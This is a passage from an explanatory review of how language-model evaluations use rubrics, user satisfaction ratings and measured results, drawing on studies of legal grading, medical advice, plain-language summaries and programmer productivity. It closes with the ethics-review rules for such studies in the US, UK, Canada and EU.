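The study is also limited because the three readers helped write the rubric after seeing which earlier essays came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. They also barely agreed with each other about creativity and natural phrasing, so the students' lead there is uncertain. Ordinary readers might prefer the models' essays too, but 18 points is a poor measure of how much better those essays are.

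### Lawyers with and without a rubric

When rubric scores differ from participants' ratings, the cause could be the rubric or the people doing the rating. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by using the same pool of practising lawyers for both methods. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of each of 30 pieces of legal work, following prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. Lawyers from the pool scored the versions with a rubric and chose between pairs of them.

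Rankings based on the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rankings based on their rubric scores. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where choices matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. Guessing would give 50%. The correlations are further apart because each ranking combines about fifty judgements, which helps a moderately accurate method far more than one close to guessing. Choosing also took the lawyers less than half as long as scoring.

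Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise strategy and persuasiveness but find them hard to list in advance. If so, rubrics can miss what experts notice as well as what users notice. But *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) points out that the prompts made the answers better or worse in every respect at once, so a general impression was enough to rank them. Real answers often differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are better suited to detecting that. Nobody had checked the 30 rubrics against graded answers either, so some of the fault may lie with them and not with rubrics in general.

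### Whose rubric?

A rubric also hides disagreement among the experts who might have written it. After reading an answer about quadratic equations, one teacher in Szymanski and colleagues' study added a criterion against describing what the discriminant does, while another wanted its implications included. The discriminant is the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many solutions there are. Almost every answer would lose a point under a rubric with both criteria.

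Experts may not follow their own stated criteria. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict the scores that nine technology experts had given to business proposals. With only general instructions, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time. The researchers then adjusted the model using information about each expert's background. Adding the experts' stated criteria to that information made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine, by up to 13 percentage points.

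Lin and colleagues conclude that experts can't fully put their judgement into words. The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. A small model may simply be bad at using written criteria, and the tests averaged fewer than 50 proposals per expert. Still, anyone who treats a rubric as the expert standard should check whether a second expert would have written a similar one.

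### When people like what a rubric rewards

Rubrics can also reward things that participants value. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi et al., 2026) tests whether models offer useful help that nobody has asked for. In one example, a user has finished planning an event installation and mentions loading the car after work. A reply that suggests packing the projector stand last, so that it comes out first, is more useful than one that just wishes them a safe drive.

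For each such moment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the rubric and answered again. Eight Prolific participants then compared the new replies with the originals, without knowing which was which. They preferred the rubric-guided reply in 115 of the 144 comparisons where they had a preference, or 80%. Even when the original had passed the rubric, they preferred the new one 70% of the time.

That is a large majority, but eight people are too few to show what users in general want. One participant, who spent a median of 20 seconds per comparison, chose the rubric-guided reply only 20% of the time, and leaving that person out raises the overall figure to 90%. The published margin of error, 74% to 86%, accounts for variation between conversations but not between participants. The question's wording probably also favoured the rubric-guided replies, because it asked participants to choose the "more helpful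 and proactive" response, and the rubric rewards proactivity.

The participants were also reading invented conversations. An extra suggestion burdens an outside reader very little, but survivors of abuse found long lists of suggestions overwhelming. A rubric that rewards unrequested help probably needs to limit how much of it counts.

### Combining rubrics and ratings

Researchers could improve a rubric by turning users' complaints into criteria. After the study of abuse advice, for example, a new criterion might require an alternative to any step that costs money or involves an account the partner controls. Chen and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which rubrics are built from models' past failures, but users need not have complained about those failures. To test complaint-based criteria, researchers could write them from the comments of half the participants and check whether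 they predict the other half's ratings. Using the same people for both steps would make the criteria look better than they are.

Szymanski and colleagues propose that experts write detailed criteria before seeing any answers and, if the budget allows, add more afterwards. Lay users would contribute criteria about usability, and models would supply basic checks that an answer does what was asked. The interviews support the assumption that these groups notice different things, but interviews can't show whether the combined rubric would score answers better.

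Users' satisfaction ratings can also supply the weights, as they did for spoken systems in PARADISE. But this would give little weight to a safety warning that users don't notice or don't like. It makes more sense to treat such warnings as minimum requirements and let users' ratings set the weights for everything else. Chen and colleagues note that adding up points can also mislead when one criterion depends on another. For example, a warning that spyware can survive a factory reset is of little use in an answer that never explains how to do one.

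Graders could also use the rubric to compare two answers. According to *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers*, an LLM judge that worked this way on American law exams did as well as one that scored each answer separately. Comparisons in which the grader also gives a reason for each criterion are still untested.

The simplest approach is to report both scores separately, as Prakash and colleagues did. The experts considered 26% of Aimee's answers safe, and survivors' confidence in its advice was 78% of the maximum. The average, 52%, would make the chatbot look mediocre. Its developers can see from the separate figures that they need to add warnings while keeping the advice easy to follow.

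## Do people who are satisfied get better results?

Satisfied people don't reliably get better results from a language model. In several experiments that measured both opinions and results, people approved of help that left them no better off, or thought it had helped more than it had. Results are harder to measure than opinions because the researcher has to know the right answer or time the task, and usually needs a comparison group.

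### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults on Prolific and asked them to imagine being ill. One of the ten scenarios described a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

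Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from the doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which one. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

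| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 1.76 times the odds of the chatbot users | No significant difference from the chatbot users |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but the people using them did so in barely a third. The control group did better than the chatbot users, but the odds in the table imply that it succeeded in at most about 48% of cases. Using a chatbot made people worse at identifying the condition and no better at deciding what to do about it.

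### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the names of conditions. The models mentioned a relevant one in 66% to 73% of conversations. On average, the success rate was therefore about 26 points lower in the conversations than when the models were given the full scenario, and at least another 34 points lower in the participants' final answers.

The first drop happened partly because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only some of the important symptoms. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

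The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line. In two other conversations, people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers call this inconsistency, but only one of the two had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of bleeding around the brain and something a doctor would have asked about.

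The second drop happened when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Some of this second drop comes from the scoring, which rewards long lists. A participant who copied out every condition the model mentioned would have been correct about 69% of the time, while one who chose a single plausible condition could easily get no credit. The question about what to do doesn't have this problem, and the gap between people and models was smaller on that question and not statistically significant for Llama 3.

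### Why exams and simulated patients didn't predict this

The researchers also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. An exam question gives the model the symptoms and a list of possible answers, so it doesn't test either of the stages where people lost information. The comparison is rough for some scenarios, since only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain.

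Simulated patients should have been a better test, because they hold a conversation. GPT-4o played the patient ten times for each scenario with each model, and was told to act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time, both much higher rates than people achieved.

The test with simulated patients overestimated real people's results by different amounts for different models and scenarios, which made it less useful for comparing them. When the simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing a course of action in one scenario than in another, real people did only about 2 or 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all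 ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

### What participants thought of the chatbots

Bean and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend language models to friends and family, but don't report how satisfied they were. The GPT-4o group was more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though it had just done worse at identifying what was wrong. A company that measured only recommendations would have concluded that GPT-4o was helping. The Llama 3 and Command R+ groups were no more likely than the control group to recommend language models.

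Participants' opinions were somewhat informative, because people were more confident about how urgent a scenario was when they had judged it correctly. GPT-4o users were about as confident as the control group, which was reasonable because the two groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

All three models date from 2024, and far better ones have since replaced them. But more medical knowledge could have helped people name the conditions only a little, because the models already named them in 95% of cases when given the full scenario. A newer model would have to get people to mention the symptoms they leave out and make its main suggestion hard to overlook. Newer models may well be better at this, but the trial didn't test them.

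People with more training may also get more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on cases with or without a language model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The students may have been better than Bean and colleagues' participants at judging the model's suggestions, but they also had more to gain. In one case, about a disease that inflames the blood vessels, none of the students without a model got the diagnosis right, whereas Bean and colleagues used common conditions that many people could recognise or look up.

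### Summaries that seem clear

Readers may also believe they have understood a text when they haven't. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared a human-written plain-language summary of each of 50 biomedical research abstracts with six versions by GPT-4. The 150 MTurk participants rated qualities such as simplicity and coherence, and answered three multiple-choice questions about the purpose, methods and results of the research. The questions were the same for every version.

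Participants gave the human and GPT-4 summaries similar ratings, apart from one GPT-4 version that they rated lower for background information. But they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading a human-written summary. Standard readability formulas did not predict this difference either, as they scored the GPT-4 versions as easier to read. The paper's discussion says that the human summaries also improved recall, but its results show no significant difference.

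A wrong answer doesn't always mean the reader misunderstood, since the summary may have left out the relevant detail. Some participants may also have answered carelessly. People who called themselves experts on the topic got all three questions wrong 51% of the time, compared with the 42% expected from guessing if each question had four options. Careless answers could have hidden a real difference in the ratings, although they didn't hide the difference in comprehension.

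Despite this, people who gave a summary higher ratings tended to understand it slightly better. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a comprehension score about 0.04 to 0.05 higher, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps people who follow a text find it clear, whoever wrote it. That could produce this correlation even if the ratings aren't useful for comparing writers.

The deposit example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of tenants are satisfied with model A's letters and 50% with model B's.

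| | Satisfied tenants who recover the deposit | Other tenants who recover it | All tenants who recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| Model B | 65% | 45% | 55% |

With either model, satisfied tenants are 20 percentage points more likely to get their deposits back. But with model A, more tenants are satisfied and fewer get their deposits back. A researcher who concluded from the link between satisfaction and results that the more satisfying model was better would choose the wrong one.

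### When the model asks questions first

A feature that makes people more satisfied can also make them check less. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 Prolific participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Each participant saw one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a smart lock installed within a week might say they would rather install it themselves, then get a self-installation plan for a lock that takes two weeks to arrive.

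| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Mental demand of judging the answer (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
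| Faulty answers where the person pointed out the fault | 38% | 30% (not significant) |

Judged only on satisfaction and reading time, the questions would have looked like a clear improvement. But people may not even have saved time, because the 55 seconds don't include the time they spent answering the questions.

The questions seem to have made people more likely to accept any answer, without making them worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty answers was 22 percentage points without the questions and 24 with them. Whether this helps people depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If rejecting a correct answer is as bad as accepting a faulty one, the figures imply that the questions help as long as fewer than 54% of answers are faulty. If accepting a faulty answer is five times as bad, the limit falls to 19%. In the experiment,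 two-thirds of the answers were faulty, which is probably far more than in ordinary use.

This calculation is a little unfair to the group without questions. The assistant had to guess their preferences at random, so some participants had good reason to change an answer that met all the requirements.

People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a faulty answer when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). They may have felt that those parts were settled, or they may have liked seeing their own preferences in the answer, but Zheng and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. General trust in the assistant hardly differed between the groups, so asking about trust would not have revealed the problem.

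### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge even a simple result, such as how long something took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers studied by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited them through its professional networks and by contacting contributors to popular GitHub projects, not through crowdsourcing, and paid them $150 an hour. They worked on software they knew well, with an average of five years' experience on each project.

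The programmers listed tasks they needed to do anyway, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Over 246 tasks, AI increased the time taken by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected it to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at around 0.6 with the times they later recorded, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct way to see what difference AI made. Some also said that the work took less effort with AI, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. Yu and colleagues' chatbot users likewise reported less effort while saving hardly any time.

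The programmers recorded their own times, but they did so task by task, and screen recordings provided a check on many tasks. METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the conclusion that AI slows programmers down.

The slowdown result is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks AI probably makes programmers faster now, but can't say by how much.

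Results are hard to measure because the people who value a tool most are the hardest to recruit for a trial that might take it away. Surveying them is easier, but they may greatly overestimate how much time they save. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median person said AI made them three times as fast, or 67% less time per task. The people, tools and tasks differed from those in the trials, so some of the gap between 67% and the measured savings may reflect a real difference in time saved.

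The survey also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to their project. METR examined seven people who gave especially high estimates of value. It could see the work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

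### When satisfaction and time improve together

Participants' opinions and results sometimes agree. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small Llama model to account for how each reply would affect the rest of a conversation, for example by asking about tone before drafting a conclusion. They then asked 201 MTurk workers to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with the trained model, the original model, or the original model prompted to ask questions.

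Compared with the original model, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. With the model that had only an instruction to ask questions, people took about 6% longer than with the original, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Asking questions was therefore not enough to save time, and the trained model probably saved time by asking better ones.

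The researchers recorded the time participants took, so that result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the assessment of quality does. Participants rated their own documents, giving those they wrote with the trained model an average of 8.5 out of 10, and no independent reader judged them. These ratings call for caution because Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that people who have answered a model's questions may be less critical of what it writes. The study shows that people finished sooner and were happier, but not that they wrote better documents.

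Satisfaction can also change when the measured result doesn't. In *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people worked on household tasks in a simulated home with three versions of a small model. The two versions with extra training both let people finish in fewer steps than the original. But participants gave much higher ratings to the one whose training had also rewarded its emotional manner, and described the other as efficient but cold. They also rated the warmer model as more helpful, although it was not clearly more efficient. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in efficiency, but participants evidently based their helpfulness ratings on more than how quickly the work got done.

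### When a rating is enough

A satisfaction rating can serve as a measure of the result if satisfaction is what the person wanted, as with a joke or a bedtime story. It can also work if people see the result before they rate the model. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it on a few rows where they know the answer, though they may miss an error that appears only in unusual cases.

In other situations, researchers need evidence from similar tasks that models with higher ratings also produce better results. A correlation between participants' ratings and their own results isn't enough, as the two deposit models show. The evidence should also come from models that differ in similar ways to those being compared. Ratings might predict results well when one model is more capable than another, but fail when one is merely warmer or asks more questions.

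Researchers should measure the result itself when people can't check the answer, when the result comes later, or when it depends on what would have happened without the model.

| What the researcher wants to claim | Is a rating enough? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| People enjoy talking to the model | Yes | Satisfaction, ideally over several weeks |
| The model's drafts need little work | Only partly | Editing time and the changes people make |
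| Readers understand the summary | No | Answers to questions about its content |
| The model helps people choose the right medical care | No | Their choices, compared with doctors' answers and a control group |
| The model makes programmers faster | No | Time on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without it |

Measuring results usually takes more participants than measuring satisfaction. A researcher would need about 480 tenants per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between recovering 46% and 55% of deposits, compared with about 175 per model for a difference of 0.3 points in satisfaction. The researcher would also have to wait for the landlords to decide.

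A cheaper option is to measure something between the rating and the final result. The researcher could record whether each tenant sends the letter, and have a housing adviser check the version sent. This would reveal letters that tenants liked but never used, and letters that lost an important point in editing. The adviser would still be predicting what landlords will do, so it would be worth following at least some disputes to the end.

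## When does such a study need ethics review?

A university researcher who asks participants how satisfied they were with a chatbot usually has to submit the study to an ethics committee, though often only for a quick check. A company that runs the same study with its own money may not need any review. Whether a study needs review depends on what the researchers want to learn, who employs or funds them, and where they and their participants are.

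The American Common Rule is the most detailed on when a study needs ethics review. Federal departments adopted it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) treats that revision as the current version. A researcher can apply the rule by asking whether the project is research, whether it collects information about living people, whether the rule binds the institution, and whether an exemption applies.

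### Is it research, and is it about people?

The regulation *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A housing charity that has ten tenants try two chatbots so it can pick one for its website probably isn't doing research in this sense. The charity is doing research if it wants to learn whether tenants in general find chatbots' letters useful.

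A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and then uses, studies or analyses it. Interaction includes any communication, so an online questionnaire counts. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for the research, which probably covers giving half the participants a chatbot that flatters them. People can also be subjects without any contact if the researcher works with identifiable private information about them, such as stored conversations with names attached.

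Most of the difficulty comes from the word "about". Suppose Prolific participants read two models' answers to a tenant whose landlord has kept a deposit, and then reply to two questions:

1. Which answer contains an error?
2. How satisfied were you, and how hard was it?

The first question is about the answers. If the researchers only want to count each model's errors, the participants are doing a job that a housing adviser or the researchers themselves could do. The second question is about the participants, because the researchers want to know what reading the answers was like for them and treat them as a sample of the people who might use the model.

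The analysis can change the answer to the first question. Chi and colleagues, for example, reported how often participants overlooked endorsement, which is a finding about people. In the deposit study, a researcher who compares how many errors younger and older participants catch is studying the participants, even though their task is the same as before.

The second question doesn't always have a clear answer either. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) quotes the review board at Whittier College, which advises that interviews about things rather than people may fall outside the definition. The board's example is asking students about cafeteria menus, and asking participants how satisfied they are with a chatbot's answer is arguably similar. But effort is hard to describe as a property of the answer alone, and a study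 that reports satisfaction by age or politics, as HUMAINE does, is clearly about people. A researcher who asks participants about both satisfaction and effort should assume that the study has human subjects.

### Are crowdworkers participants or extra staff?

Universities have disagreed for years about whether these studies need ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues, cited by Kaushik and colleagues, counted 703 crowdsourcing papers at the top language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, and only 14 mentioned ethics review or an exemption. Some of the other teams may have obtained a review without mentioning it, but many may have thought they didn't need one.

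Kaushik and colleagues argue that people who only label data are extra staff. They start from the premise that if a researcher and a crowdworker can do the same task, it belongs in the same category whoever does it. For example, some teams have paid crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justify a label, while another team highlighted them itself. So the researcher and the crowdworker are either both staff or both human subjects.

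They give three reasons for classing labellers as staff rather than subjects. First, researchers who label their own data don't seem to be experimenting on themselves. Second, the labels come from the labellers but aren't about them, and researchers use the labels to build a study's materials, not as the evidence it analyses. Third, if everyone who supplied useful information through interaction were a subject, every member of every research team would be one too, which is absurd.

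Shmueli and colleagues take the opposite view and suggest treating all such crowdwork as research on human subjects. Some boards come close to this. Loyola University's guidance counts a project as human subjects research if researchers interact with participants through surveys, interviews, assessments or observation and will present or publish the work. This broad approach is easy to apply and errs on the side of protection, but it leaves out the "about whom" condition in the definition.

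Another objection is that the law often treats the same work differently depending on whether an employee or a contractor does it. Kaushik and colleagues reply that a contract changes what people are entitled to, but not whether they are doing work or taking part in research. This seems right, but it also exposes the weak point in their position, which leaves the protection of labellers to employment and workplace-safety rules. Those rules help only where they cover crowdwork, and a person paid by the task may have neither an employer nor anywhere to complain, while a member of a research team usually has both.

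People who do the more unpleasant tasks can also count as staff. In one study they discuss, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. On their reading, these workers may not be human subjects, while someone who rates their satisfaction with a soup recipe is. Their argument explains well what the rule covers but is a poor guide to which tasks could hurt someone, so a researcher planning a distressing labelling task should consider asking for a review anyway.

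### Splitting a study in two

Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole, in that research that would need review if one team did all of it may not need review if one team collects the data and another analyses it. Several teams paid crowdworkers to write questions or sentences, trained models on them, and published the data with an anonymous code for each worker. Geva and colleagues later used such datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a text. The first teams may not have needed review because they analysed nothing about the workers, and Geva and colleagues may not have needed it because they had only anonymous data and never dealt with the workers.

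The same could happen with the deposit study. One team could collect error reports along with participants' ages and reading times, analyse only the models' errors, and publish all the data without names. A second team could then use the data to study which age groups miss errors. Nobody would have reviewed how the first team treated the participants. A single team could also do both parts under two separate protocols.

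Kaushik and colleagues would close the first route by adding the word "releases" to the definition, so that a team would need approval before publishing data that others could use to study the participants. They would close the second by having boards review a series of related studies together. Neither change is in the current rule, and both have drawbacks. The first would affect almost any team that publishes individual ratings with participant codes. Other researchers need this data to check how strict or consistent the raters were. The second depends on researchers foreseeing what they will want to ask of the data, and in machine learning they often think of the question afterwards.

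### Does the rule bind the institution?

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A grant from a private foundation doesn't bring a study under the rule, but the university's own policy often requires review anyway. Ohio University's *Using Third Party/Crowdsourcing Platforms for Participant Recruitment and Study Distribution*, for instance, requires a submission for all research on human subjects, so researchers there must submit privately funded studies too.

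### Which studies are exempt?

Two exemptions matter for studies of model outputs. The first covers research that involves only surveys, interviews, educational tests or the observation of public behaviour. The study must also meet one of three conditions:

- The researcher's records don't readily identify anyone.
- Disclosing the answers wouldn't expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
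- The records do identify people, but a board has carried out a limited review of how the researcher will protect their privacy.

Reading two fixed answers and rating them could count as a survey. If the researcher randomly assigns people to different chatbots, or has them write a letter with one, the study probably includes an intervention and needs the second exemption, for "benign behavioral interventions". This exemption covers adults who agree in advance to an intervention that is brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think people will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing, and the study must meet one of the same three privacy conditions.

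An advisory committee to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) worked through these terms with examples in its recommendations (HHS, 2017). It takes "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. Data collection can take longer if it is separate from the intervention. The committee wouldn't exempt playing music in nursing-home bedrooms every night for two weeks, which would be harmless but not brief. By the same reasoning, half an hour of writing a letter with a chatbot qualifies, but two weeks of daily conversations with one doesn't.

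The committee also considered a simulated dating app in which a member of the research team rejects every student. It would not exempt this study, because many students would feel humiliated, both by the rejection and by learning that it was staged. A chatbot instructed to belittle people would raise the same problem. Boredom and the mild stress of a timed task are acceptable.

A study can lose its exemption because of how it measures effort. Under the exemption, researchers may collect spoken or written answers, typed entries, and audio or video recordings. The committee accepted timing people on a puzzle and filming their eye movements, but not taking their blood pressure or reading their steps from a fitness tracker. An exempt study could therefore use NASA-TLX and time participants, but not have them wear a heart-rate monitor.

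This exemption allows deception only if participants agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them or keep them unaware of the study's purpose. In the committee's example, restaurant customers know that they will fill in a survey and learn some details only afterwards, but not that the study is about tipping. A study of flattering chatbots could work the same way. Researchers may be withholding more than they realise, since the University of Pennsylvania's *Using MTurk in Research*, which also applies to Prolific, counts it as deception or incomplete disclosure if participants aren't told about random assignment.

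Here is how the rules would probably apply to several versions of the deposit study at an American university.

| Version of the study | About the participants? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants mark errors, and researchers count them for each model | Probably not | Outside the rule, unless the board counts any interaction |
| Researchers also compare who misses the errors | Yes | Exempt |
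| Participants write a letter with a chatbot for half an hour, then rate satisfaction and effort | Yes | Exempt |
| The same, with a heart-rate monitor | Yes | Not exempt |
| Participants use the chatbot every day for two weeks | Yes | Not exempt |
| The chatbot belittles participants | Yes | Not exempt |

A study that isn't exempt doesn't always go before the full board. If the risk is minimal, it may qualify for an expedited review.

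Live chats are harder to classify than this table suggests, because nobody knows in advance what the model will write. A researcher has little reason to expect anything offensive when someone asks an ordinary chatbot about a deposit. There is more reason to expect it from an experimental model without its usual safeguards, or in conversations about suicide.

The survey exemption has no condition about distress, so a survey of people whose partners have abused them could qualify if the answers were anonymous. A university may reasonably want to review such a study more closely than the federal rule requires.

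### Is a Prolific ID anonymous?

Researchers on Prolific see a participant's ID code instead of their name. Prolific calls the data pseudonymised and warns that they aren't necessarily anonymous. Ohio University tells researchers not to describe such data as collected anonymously, though they may say they record no identifiers if nobody can readily link the code to a person. Mechanical Turk codes are a greater privacy risk because they can lead to someone's Amazon profile, and the University of Pittsburgh treats them as identifiable private information.

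The conversations may identify people more easily than the codes do. A tenant who pastes in the landlord's email may reveal two names and an address, even if the researcher never asked for them. The study can then be exempt only if the researcher shows that disclosure would do no damage or obtains the limited review. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics worry AI is making supposedly anonymous data easier to re-identify. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine, at least every four years, what counts as identifiable.

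### Who decides that a study is exempt?

Kaushik and colleagues maintain that only a review board can certify a study as exempt, and that researchers bound by the rule break it if they start without asking the board, even if the study would have qualified. Researchers sometimes take "exempt" to mean instead that they can skip the board.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the rule, is less strict. Its *Exempt Research Determination* says the regulations don't specify who decides whether a study is exempt, or even require that it be somebody other than the researcher. But HHS has long advised universities not to let researchers decide alone, because they have an interest in the answer. It would accept a yes-or-no checklist that lets researchers file the form and start the same day, as long as the checklist gives correct results. This guidance still cites the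 section number from before the 2017 revision.

In practice, the institution decides how exemptions work, and the researcher has to follow its procedure. Purdue University's *Exemption Determinations* (2020) gives the decision to the university's human-research office, the board, or people they designate. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* describes a process in which researchers assess their own studies and the university verifies the result. If several institutions work together, each may have to agree, as Ohio State's *Exempt Research* requires for studies with outside collaborators.

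An exemption covers only the study that the institution assessed. A researcher who later adds a heart-rate monitor, or extends a half-hour session to a week, needs to ask again whether the study is exempt.

### Participants and researchers in other countries

Ohio State points out that an American exemption does not apply abroad, so an American researcher who recruits British or Kenyan participants must also check the rules in those countries. The University of Pittsburgh and Ohio University advise excluding people abroad unless the research needs them. This simplifies approval, but a study limited to people in the United States can't show how satisfied people elsewhere are.

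In the United Kingdom, the requirement comes mostly from universities and funders, although some research, such as trials of medicines, needs review by law. The guidance page *Research Ethics* describes independent review as often "a funder, institutional, or legal requirement", and adds that journals frequently ask for it too. The University of East Anglia's *Does your work or study require ethical approval* tells all staff and students to obtain approval before starting research involving humans. The UK has no general exemption for surveys like the American one, though universities commonly give low-risk studies a shorter review.

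Researchers without a university have to make other arrangements. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Advice for independent researchers and small charities* states that they are responsible for complying with data-protection law, and that they need insurance and someone independent to handle complaints.

Canadian universities must follow a national policy, TCPS 2, to receive money from the three federal research agencies. It defines participants as people whose data or responses are relevant to answering the research question. That could include the people who mark errors in the deposit study, since the researchers can't compare the models without their responses. Low-risk surveys generally still need review, but one or more committee members can review them without a full meeting.

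York University's *Research Using Crowdsourcing Platforms and Other Online Panels* interprets the Canadian policy for sites such as Prolific. It describes these sites as suitable mainly for minimal-risk research and calls for a strong justification for studies of vulnerable people, highly sensitive topics or health information. Researchers at York may use only mild deception with online participants, so they can't give them false feedback or have a team member pose as another participant. The simulated dating app would not be acceptable at York either.

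In the European Union, data-protection law applies whenever a study uses personal data, which may include ratings linked to a Prolific ID. Among other things, the law requires a lawful reason for using the data, but it doesn't require ethics review for every survey. Whether a study needs review depends on national law, the university and the funder. American universities may also have to comply with European law. The University of Pittsburgh, for example, expects researchers to address it if they collect data from people in the European Economic Area.

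The EU's AI Act adds a consent requirement for some tests. The Act excludes research on AI systems before they go on the market, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. For real-world tests of high-risk systems, *Article 61* requires participants' freely given, informed consent beforehand. They must be told, among other things, the test's purpose, its duration and any inconvenience it may cause. The authorities can suspend, stop or order changes to a test that breaks the rules.

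These provisions originally covered the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include recruitment, education and emergency triage. An amendment of July 2026 extended them to more systems, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a note by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The new provisions have applied since 2 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*). Most rating studies still fall outside them. For example, a Prolific participant who imagines having a severe headache and asks a chatbot what to do isn't testing it in real-world conditions. A hospital that tries out a new triage system on arriving patients is doing real-world testing, and may need an ethics review as well as the patients' consent.

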